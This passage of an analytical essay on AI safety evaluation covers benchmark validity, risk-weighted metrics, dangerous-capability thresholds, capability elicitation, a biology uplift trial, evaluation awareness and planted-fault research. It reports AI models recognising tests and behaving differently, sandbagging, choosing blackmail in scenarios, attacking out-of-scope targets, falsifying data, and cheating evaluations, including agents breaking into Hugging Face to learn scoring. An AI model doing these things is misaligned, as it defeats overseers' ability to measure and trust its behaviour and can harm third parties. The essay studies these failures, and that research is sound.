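Ordinary benchmarks have a version of this problem. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked the models so similarly that the two labels hardly distinguish anything. But picking the wrong ordinary benchmark will still give roughly the same order of models, which may not be true of bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues do not blame the designers for all of this. Bias may consist of several properties that do not vary together, in which case two good tests could disagree. If so, a company that publishes a single bias score has chosen one of those properties without disclosing the choice.

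Rankings also differ between benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It was the worst of the same 18 at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge records of what other agents did. The two benchmarks measure different things, so both could be right. But AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

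R-Judge's main metric has a cruder fault, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time outscores some of the models tested. The metric is F1, which combines the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that it labels "unsafe". Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7 per cent are unsafe, so the program's two shares are 0.527 and 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

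Wang and colleagues also compared capability with two other kinds of safety. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe choices. This weakened to −0.16 after the team added 19 models. Similarly expanding the sample for jailbreak resistance raised its correlation with capability from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes are within the margin of error, and the study is small and exploratory. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the negative jailbreak correlations of 2024 are a lasting feature of capable models. Models of similar capability from different companies also differed in safety, which is consistent with training choices affecting safety.

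### What a failure rate leaves out

When a benchmark does measure the behaviour it names, its score is usually a failure rate, the share of test prompts on which the model did the wrong thing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compare this with how safety engineers treat risk, as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An engineering standard may set a maximum probability of dangerous failure for a component, and regulators can then argue about whether it is acceptable. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found little of this reasoning in them.

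| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks that people have already identified and specified | 170 | 81% |
| Looks for risks that nobody has foreseen | 2 | 1% |
| Reduces safety mainly or entirely to pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Grades how severe a harm is | 36 | 17% |
| Grades severity and justifies the grades | 14 | 7% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
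| Tests only single exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |

The first row is not very surprising, because a benchmark needs a rule for marking answers, and nobody can write a rule for a danger nobody has thought of. In Kuhn's terms, a benchmark designer first has to turn a danger into a puzzle. The two exceptions were more exploratory. In one, researchers used a language model to write new tests and found behaviour they had not anticipated. In the other, researchers let several models interact and watched what happened. Another 33 benchmarks search for new examples of familiar risks, such as new ways to jailbreak a model.

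Two systems with the same failure rate can pose different risks. Suppose each handles a million requests a day and wrongly helps with 2 per cent of the dangerous ones. One is a homework tutor for schools, where one request in 10,000 is dangerous, so it helps with 2 of 100 dangerous requests a day. The other is a public chatbot, where one in 1,000 is dangerous, so it helps with 20 of 1,000. A benchmark would score them as equally safe, though the chatbot does ten times as much harm if the harms are equally bad.

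Severity can change the answer again. If each of the tutor's failures did 50 times as much harm as each of the chatbot's, perhaps because the tutor's users are children, the tutor would cause 2 × 50 = 100 units of harm a day and the chatbot 20. Yu and colleagues propose this kind of calculation, which finds the expected harm by multiplying the failure rate, the frequency of the dangerous situation and the severity of the result.

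They apply part of it to real data. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6 per cent of prompts for sexual content and 84.7 per cent of prompts about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with chatbots, about 5.9 per cent of requests concerned sexual content and 0.8 per cent violence or extremism. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching frequency gives roughly 103 failures per 10,000 requests for sexual content and 12 for violence. Two nearly equal scores conceal a difference of more than eight times. (This is a difference between kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest that whole systems with similar scores can differ just as much, but this calculation cannot show it, because it assumes the same mix of requests for every model.)

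They attempt the whole calculation for copyright, using court filings and records of takedown notices, and estimate a liability of around 10,000 dollars a year for a medium-sized platform. They intend this only as a rough order of magnitude. Even this estimate is possible only because courts and archives count copyright cases. No comparable records exist for attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so a severity estimate for such an attack would be mostly guesswork.

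The engineering model also fits accidents better than attacks. A brake wears out without anyone trying to make it fail, but someone trying to misuse a model can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The frequency of dangerous requests in ordinary conversations would be a poor guide to that risk.

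Benchmark designers have a reasonable defence against part of this criticism. They do not know where a company will use its model, so they cannot say how often it will receive dangerous requests. We accept that a crash test shows how a car holds up in a collision without predicting how often its owner will crash. The company that releases a model is better placed to estimate how often dangerous requests will occur. Designers could still state what their test omits and explain any severity grades, but according to Yu and colleagues' figures, most do not.

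### Who decides what counts as safe?

Lotfi and colleagues think safety benchmarks have a more basic problem than the choice of metric. They argue that when researchers test ability, the task itself determines the right answer. A photograph either contains a bird or does not, and the rules of Go are fixed. No such fact settles whether a model is aligned or safe, so people have to agree on a standard first, and their standards conflict, depend on the setting and change over time.

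Fairness is one of their examples, because mathematicians have proved that some reasonable criteria of fairness cannot all hold at once. For example, a bank might use a program to flag loan applicants who will not repay. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would.

| Invented results | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
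| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable applicants wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program looks fair by two measures and quite unfair by the third. As long as the groups default at different rates, no program that wrongly flags anyone can make all three figures equal across the groups. People could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the program is fair, so anyone who builds a bias benchmark has to choose what counts as fair.

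Lotfi and colleagues conclude from this that the long record of capability benchmarks is not a reason to trust safety benchmarks. Researchers spent decades learning that better capability scores usually went with better systems, and they have not yet established that better safety scores go with safer ones. If they start competing on safety benchmarks too early, they will make progress on whichever measure happened to catch on first.

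The history of refusal tests partly supports this. Many early benchmarks gave a model credit for refusing harmful requests, so a model that refused nearly everything would have scored very well. Other researchers then built tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores on one kind of test tend to have low scores on the other. The early benchmarks did leave out something important, as Lotfi and colleagues would expect. But researchers noticed the omission and corrected it with another benchmark, which suggests that a mistaken measure need not guide research indefinitely.

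The contrast with capability benchmarks is also less sharp than they make it. For ImageNet, someone had to decide whether a photograph of a strawberry and an apple should carry one label or two, and users of Chatbot Arena disagree about which answer is better. ImageNet is easier because people already agree about what a strawberry is.

Some safety properties do have a ground truth. If a user lets an agent read her calendar but forbids it to send messages, a program can check afterwards whether it sent any, without relying on a theory of human values. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, works in a similar way. It tests whether an agent will follow hostile instructions planted in the material it reads, then inspects the simulated environment to score the result. It checks both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed its assigned task, so an agent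 cannot earn full marks by doing nothing.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks can handle practical requirements such as speed and energy use, but they treat all of safety as contested. It would be more accurate to treat only part of it that way. Once people have written down an agent's permissions, whether it exceeded them is a question of fact. People can still disagree about what the permissions should be and about cases they do not cover. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy her files, it may be unclear whether she has permitted it to delete the old ones. An agent could also stay within its permissions and do damage that nobody had thought to forbid, like the cleaning robot with the vase.

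This narrower argument still counts against broad scores for "safety" or "alignment". It also answers the complaint, which Lotfi and colleagues anticipate, that safety needs more measurement, not less. They agree that it needs measurement, and object only to using a metric to decide which research succeeds before anyone has checked that metric against the real goal. They add that governments are beginning to write benchmarks into regulation, where a bad choice is much harder to undo than in a research community.

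### Old faults and new ones

Many of these problems already appeared in earlier machine learning benchmarks. A bias test that mostly measures reasoning has the same fault as a lung test that mostly detects chest drains. Different agent benchmarks rank different models first, much as the SuperGLUE rankings changed with the choice of tasks. Safety researchers can also use the existing remedies, which include reporting each result separately, comparing a benchmark with others meant to measure the same thing, and trying it on a program that always gives the same answer.

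Safety benchmarks also inherit the confusion between what is measured and what is claimed, and it does more damage here. Researchers who mistake knowledge for reasoning have only mislabelled one useful ability as another, but if they mistake ability for safety, people may be reassured by a change that makes a model more dangerous. AgentHarm shows that the opposite error is also possible, because a weak model can pass when it is too incompetent to do the harm it attempts. A company that trusted that result might not expect a more capable successor to succeed.

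The other new faults come from what people want to know. Someone choosing between two image classifiers can usually treat all wrong labels alike, so a simple error rate is enough. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often dangerous situations will arise and how bad the failures would be. For contested properties, she also needs a standard that other people accept. It is also harder for her to learn from experience. Engineers who rely on a misleading speech benchmark find out when customers complain that the system mishears them, but it may be years before anyone notices that a model would help with a rare and catastrophic attack.

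## Where does testing for danger part from the benchmark method?

A ranking is little help in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In one week of November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on an independent index of model ability. That same week, OpenAI let only approved security customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos 5.2.

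Companies rely partly on dangerous-capability evaluations to decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. Unlike benchmarks, these evaluations are meant to find out whether a model can do something harmful enough to require safeguards. Testers judge the result against a threshold. Testing is also more difficult because many of the models can recognise a test.

### Thresholds instead of rankings

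OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also "Critical" if the model, given only a general goal, can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level.

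A benchmark could not settle whether Astra had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

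These few successes counted for more than the perfect score, but OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because the rule requires success against "many" systems and the expert tests it describes involved one browser and one operating system. It makes sense to lean towards caution in such a case, since a company that wrongly decides a model is dangerous loses time and annoys some customers, while other people may suffer if it wrongly decides the model is safe.

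Ranking models by their average score can even put the less dangerous one first. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at a ten-step attack on a practice network. Model A completes exactly seven steps every time. Model B stops after two steps in nine attempts and completes all ten in the other. A's average progress is 70 per cent and B's is (9 × 20 + 100)/10, or 28 per cent. A leaderboard of average progress would put A far ahead, but only B has shown it can carry out the whole attack, and a real attacker can usually try again.

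Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has a nearly 6 per cent chance (0.75¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n for large n. Ten failures leave open a success rate of up to 26 per cent, and a thousand leave open one of up to 0.3 per cent. Ruling out rare successes therefore takes a great many attempts.

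OpenAI scores some of its safety tests this way too. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help, changing its approach after each reply. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's n attempts. The pass rate cannot rise as n grows, so a score means little without the number of attempts.

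Burden and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses the word "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses. A company could publish excellent capability scores and still have done very little to identify risks.

A threshold can oblige a company to hold a model back, but companies also do so without one. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), the company moved the first stage of training its next models from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it.

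### Drawing out what a model can do

The organisers of the ImageNet contest could trust entrants to show their models at their best, because everyone wanted a high score. Testers looking for dangerous abilities cannot assume they are seeing a model's best performance. The model's makers may have trained it to refuse, or the tester may phrase the request badly or fail to supply a tool that a criminal would have. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers call overcoming these obstacles capability elicitation.

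Testing for danger requires unusual access. When METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version as well as the final one, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. OpenAI likewise obtained Astra's results on the new V8 test with a form of access it reserves for cyber defenders, because the ordinary version has stricter limits.

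Nobody can show that elicitation is complete. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better tester. In this respect evaluators are worse off than engineers who load a bridge until it breaks.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A model may also answer questions about a dangerous task very well without enabling anyone to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

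The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques. Their tasks stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus does not cause disease. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

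The method comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to separate a drug's effect from differences between patients. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they could not later choose the comparison that looked best. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, but the participants knew their own group because they could tell whether they were using a chatbot.

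The trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean the models were a hindrance, to 2.62.

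Other results point in the same direction. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher among people with models. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest.

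This was still far less than people had feared after the best models outscored experts on written biology tests. Part of the gap comes from what such tests leave out. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. But 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, so some of the gap may come from participants not getting all the help the models could give.

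A trial like this also does not directly answer the threshold question, because it compares averages for two groups of ordinary beginners, whereas a government worries about the most capable and determined misuser. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. They also tested models from mid-2025, which companies had already improved on by the time the study appeared.

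### Models that recognise a test

An image classifier gives a photograph the same label whether it comes from a contest or a customer's phone. Benchmark researchers could therefore assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Language models have weakened this assumption because they can detect signs that a request is artificial and recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

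The simplest way to detect a model's awareness that it is being tested is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several early results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of the runs in some of its tests. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier models, and its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 adds that the awareness is "not always verbalized".

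In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting, and 50.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, that it might be under evaluation. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

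A model that recognises tests can appear safer than it is. Suppose a model falsifies data in 2 per cent of the runs it takes to be real and never in a run it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, testers will see a rate of 0.2 per cent. They would see the same rate from a model that recognises no tests and falsifies data 0.2 per cent of the time everywhere, but the first model would falsify data ten times as often in real use. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test helps only if the model never recognises a test without mentioning it.

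Li and colleagues measured recognition more directly by showing a model records of models at work and asking it up to five questions about each, such as whether the output was likely to serve a user or be scored by an evaluator. They used 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each record's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. If three test records score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the test record scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

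The 12 models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple formula applied to the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each.

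These figures show whether a model can tell a test from real use when someone asks or examines it, but not how often it considers the question unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that cannot make this distinction when asked is unlikely to make it spontaneously. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

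A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes what the model does. A student who recognises a practice exam, for example, may answer it exactly as she would a real one. The evidence on whether recognition changes models' behaviour is conflicting.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of models during tests for covert actions, such as withholding information that a user needed. The models acted covertly less often when their reasoning included the idea that they were being tested, and more often when the researchers removed that idea. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this study and a later one by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to models with public parameters and found at most small effects on their answers. The two studies tested different models and measured different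 behaviour, so both results may be right.

Other researchers change a model's internal activity instead of its words. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a prompt at one stage of the network. They average h over prompts that look like tests, subtract its average over ordinary prompts, and call the difference v. They then replace h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If v captures the model's recognition of tests, the model should now treat a test more like ordinary use.

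Anthropic tried an intervention of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, and other results changed little, according to Anthropic's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it takes a situation to be real. Another is that it recognizes suspicious requests partly by checking for signs of a test, in which case it would do the same with real criminals. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

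*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, describes a similar outcome. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with this intervention, the model misbehaved less than two earlier models did without it.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges inside a simulation. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by offering malicious code to a simulated open-source project. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it rightly judges to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would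 do on the real internet. But a model that is careless in simulations is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell them from real environments. The institute adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permissions.

### One set of runs and three estimates

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model's behavior can make even a test of ability hard to score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

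GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
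|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the testers discard those five attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule would put the time horizon above eight hours. There are few long tasks, so each decision about them changes the estimate a lot.

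METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success is misleading in a different way, because finding a hidden answer does not show that a model can do nearly seven weeks of programming. It does show some skill at getting round restrictions, which a tester looking for danger would want to record separately.

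Anthropic made the same kind of decision as METR with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it marked three more answers as wrong because the model had reached them in unintended ways. With so few answers changed, the best score for a single agent fell only slightly, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they appear to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

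### What evaluators keep from benchmarks

Much of this work still resembles DARPA's speech tests, for which David Pallett set the rules in 1987. METR runs a fixed set of tasks and counts how many the model completes. OpenAI refused to rely on ExploitBench alone, but the test it built next was also a set of problems scored by success rate. Like most of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, these tests cover dangers that somebody has already thought of.

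Tests for danger reach ceilings too. OpenAI retired two of its older tests for prompt injection, the use of hostile text to redirect an agent, because recent models had saturated them. It had earlier introduced a harder set of conversations for the same reason. METR's suite also has a ceiling, because tasks that take people up to a day cannot reliably measure a time horizon of several weeks.

Small choices of wording matter at least as much as they did on translation leaderboards. When the UK AI Security Institute told Astra more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, out-of-scope attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs (12 per cent) to 2 in 500 (0.4 per cent). Both numbers are useful, but neither is the single rate at which Astra exceeds its permissions. A company that published only the first would give a very different impression from one that published only the second.

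Safety testing also still uses rankings. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on the basis of a test that gave models tempting opportunities to attack the systems around a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. A comparison with the previous model can show improvement, but the threshold question is whether the new model is safe enough. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

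After its own measurement broke down, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in ability. This was reasonable, since a sudden leap on only one suite would be surprising. But relying on these scores means that faults in ordinary benchmarks, such as coding tests that reject correct answers, can affect a decision about danger.

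Evaluators depend more on the developer than benchmark researchers usually did. Anyone could download ImageNet and rerun a published model on it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 rather than the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

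### An anomaly or a puzzle?

Evaluation awareness has some features of a Kuhnian anomaly, which a framework cannot easily absorb, and some of a puzzle, which has an assured solution.

Researchers who treat models' awareness of being tested as a puzzle can point to progress. Li and colleagues have turned it into a benchmark with a score, a calibration set and held-out data. They found that questions chosen for one model may work less well on another, lowering the AUROC by up to 0.08, so they choose questions separately for each model. They also found that every model they asked, regardless of which company made it, rated records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. Researchers who mix records from different models in a comparison can therefore mistake a writing style for a sign of testing. Li and colleagues propose that evaluators publish an awareness score next to every safety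 result, much as Ren and colleagues propose publishing each benchmark's correlation with capability.

Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make evaluation more scientific in similarly practical ways. Burden and colleagues want evaluators to combine methods from traditions that have little contact with each other. Hong and colleagues recommend checking safety assessments in the physical world and recording how far people get in a task, as well as whether they finish it. OpenAI researchers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by removing the last reply from real conversations and having a new model write one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even when they replaced several messages.

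Volkswagen set a precedent outside AI by selling diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators could keep measuring emissions because they could also measure them on the road. On this view, evaluation awareness resembles the moon's motion in the 1740s, a stubborn problem that needs better work within the same framework.

One reason to call evaluation awareness an anomaly is that it undermines the assumption that performance on a held-out test set stands in for performance elsewhere. If a model can recognise a test, that assumption can fail even when the examples are representative in every respect except that they are tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess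 a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In normal science, a researcher who cannot get a result usually blames her own skill, but this evaluator had reason to doubt that the test could produce a meaningful result at all.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for a framework that measures progress by scores, because a better score may be a reason for more concern. METR thinks that nobody can resolve this by testing a finished model before release, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

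Testers may not find a way to stop models from recognising tests. They are trying to make their tests more realistic, but companies are making models better at noticing details, and the newer models in Li and colleagues' study recognised tests more reliably than the older ones. Examining a model's internals may help, but outside evaluators seldom have that access, and Anthropic's experiments could be interpreted in more than one way.

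The result is an anomaly for the benchmark method, because people who build image benchmarks had no reason to consider it. It is not an anomaly for the AI safety researchers who borrowed the method, since they already suspected that it might fail in this way. They had discussed the possibility for years, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already cited the digital organisms that "played dead".

The two answers also apply to different parts of the problem. Whether a model can tell a test from real use is nearly a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because researchers know the correct label for each record and can count the errors. Whether a model behaves differently when it believes its actions have consequences is much less like a puzzle, because the only decisive evidence comes from real use. For common failures, a company can collect that evidence by monitoring its own products and comparing the results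 with its tests. But a catastrophic failure might happen only once, and the comparison would come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

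## Does safety research without benchmarks stand outside the paradigm?

Many AI safety researchers neither compete for a score nor test models against a threshold. Some train a model to misbehave and study what happens. Others study what goes on inside a model, which is called interpretability, or try to work out in theory how a capable system could go wrong. Without a score, they need another way to know whether they have made progress.

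### Faults that researchers plant

Biologists who study a disease often breed mice that have it. Safety researchers similarly train "model organisms", which are models they deliberately give a fault. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned.

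The people who run such an experiment need a hypothesis that the result could contradict, not the best score. Someone who suspects that the insecure code made the models go wrong, for instance, can train the same models on secure code and compare. If those models go wrong as well, she has to give up her explanation.

Researchers also plant faults to test auditing techniques. Marks and colleagues, whose work is another of Carlsmith's examples, examined whether different techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. An audit like this is close to a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because whoever planted the fault knows that there is something to find and can check the auditors' answer. An auditor who examines an ordinary new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, so if she finds nothing, she cannot tell whether the model is sound or her methods are poor.

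Even a technique that does well on planted faults may be hard to rely on. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of models with a fault and 10 per cent of those without. If 50 of 1,000 new models are faulty, it will flag 45 of them along with 95 models that have no fault, so only about a third of the flagged models will be faulty. It will also miss five faulty models. These figures assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

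*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers have to accept this uncertainty. They can't safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes such as model organisms. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the advanced model, because experiments on the substitute can't settle that.

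### A result judged by experiment

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published an interpretability result that began with global workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work without our awareness, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared space that many of these processes can read. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of someone reading a sentence. Her brain adjusts her posture and turns lines and curves into words without her noticing, but she can describe an image that comes to mind.

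A person can put the contents of this shared space into words, hold them in mind deliberately, reason with them and use them for new tasks. Only a small part of the brain's activity enters the space at any moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) asks whether language models have internal representations with the same five properties.

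They searched for these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer a long list of numbers, h, represents the model's state at one position in the text. If a small change in h makes the model more likely to produce the word "seven", now or later, the researchers treat that change as pointing towards the idea of seven. For each layer ℓ they calculated

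J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

which is the average effect that a small change at position t has on the model's final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. They averaged over 1,000 prompts, because one prompt might lead the model to say a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. They then multiplied h by J(ℓ) and applied the model's own last step, which turns numbers into words. This gave them a ranked list of words that the model was disposed to say.

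When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens as it counted, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. Suggestive words alone are weak evidence, so the researchers also intervened. While the model processed a Spanish passage, they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The theory predicts this difference, because routine work should not depend on the shared space.

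Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their views in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, judged the evidence by asking whether a simpler explanation could account for it. For example, a model that completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" may first represent France and then Paris, or it may combine a general representation of Frenchness with one of a capital city, without using France as an intermediate step.

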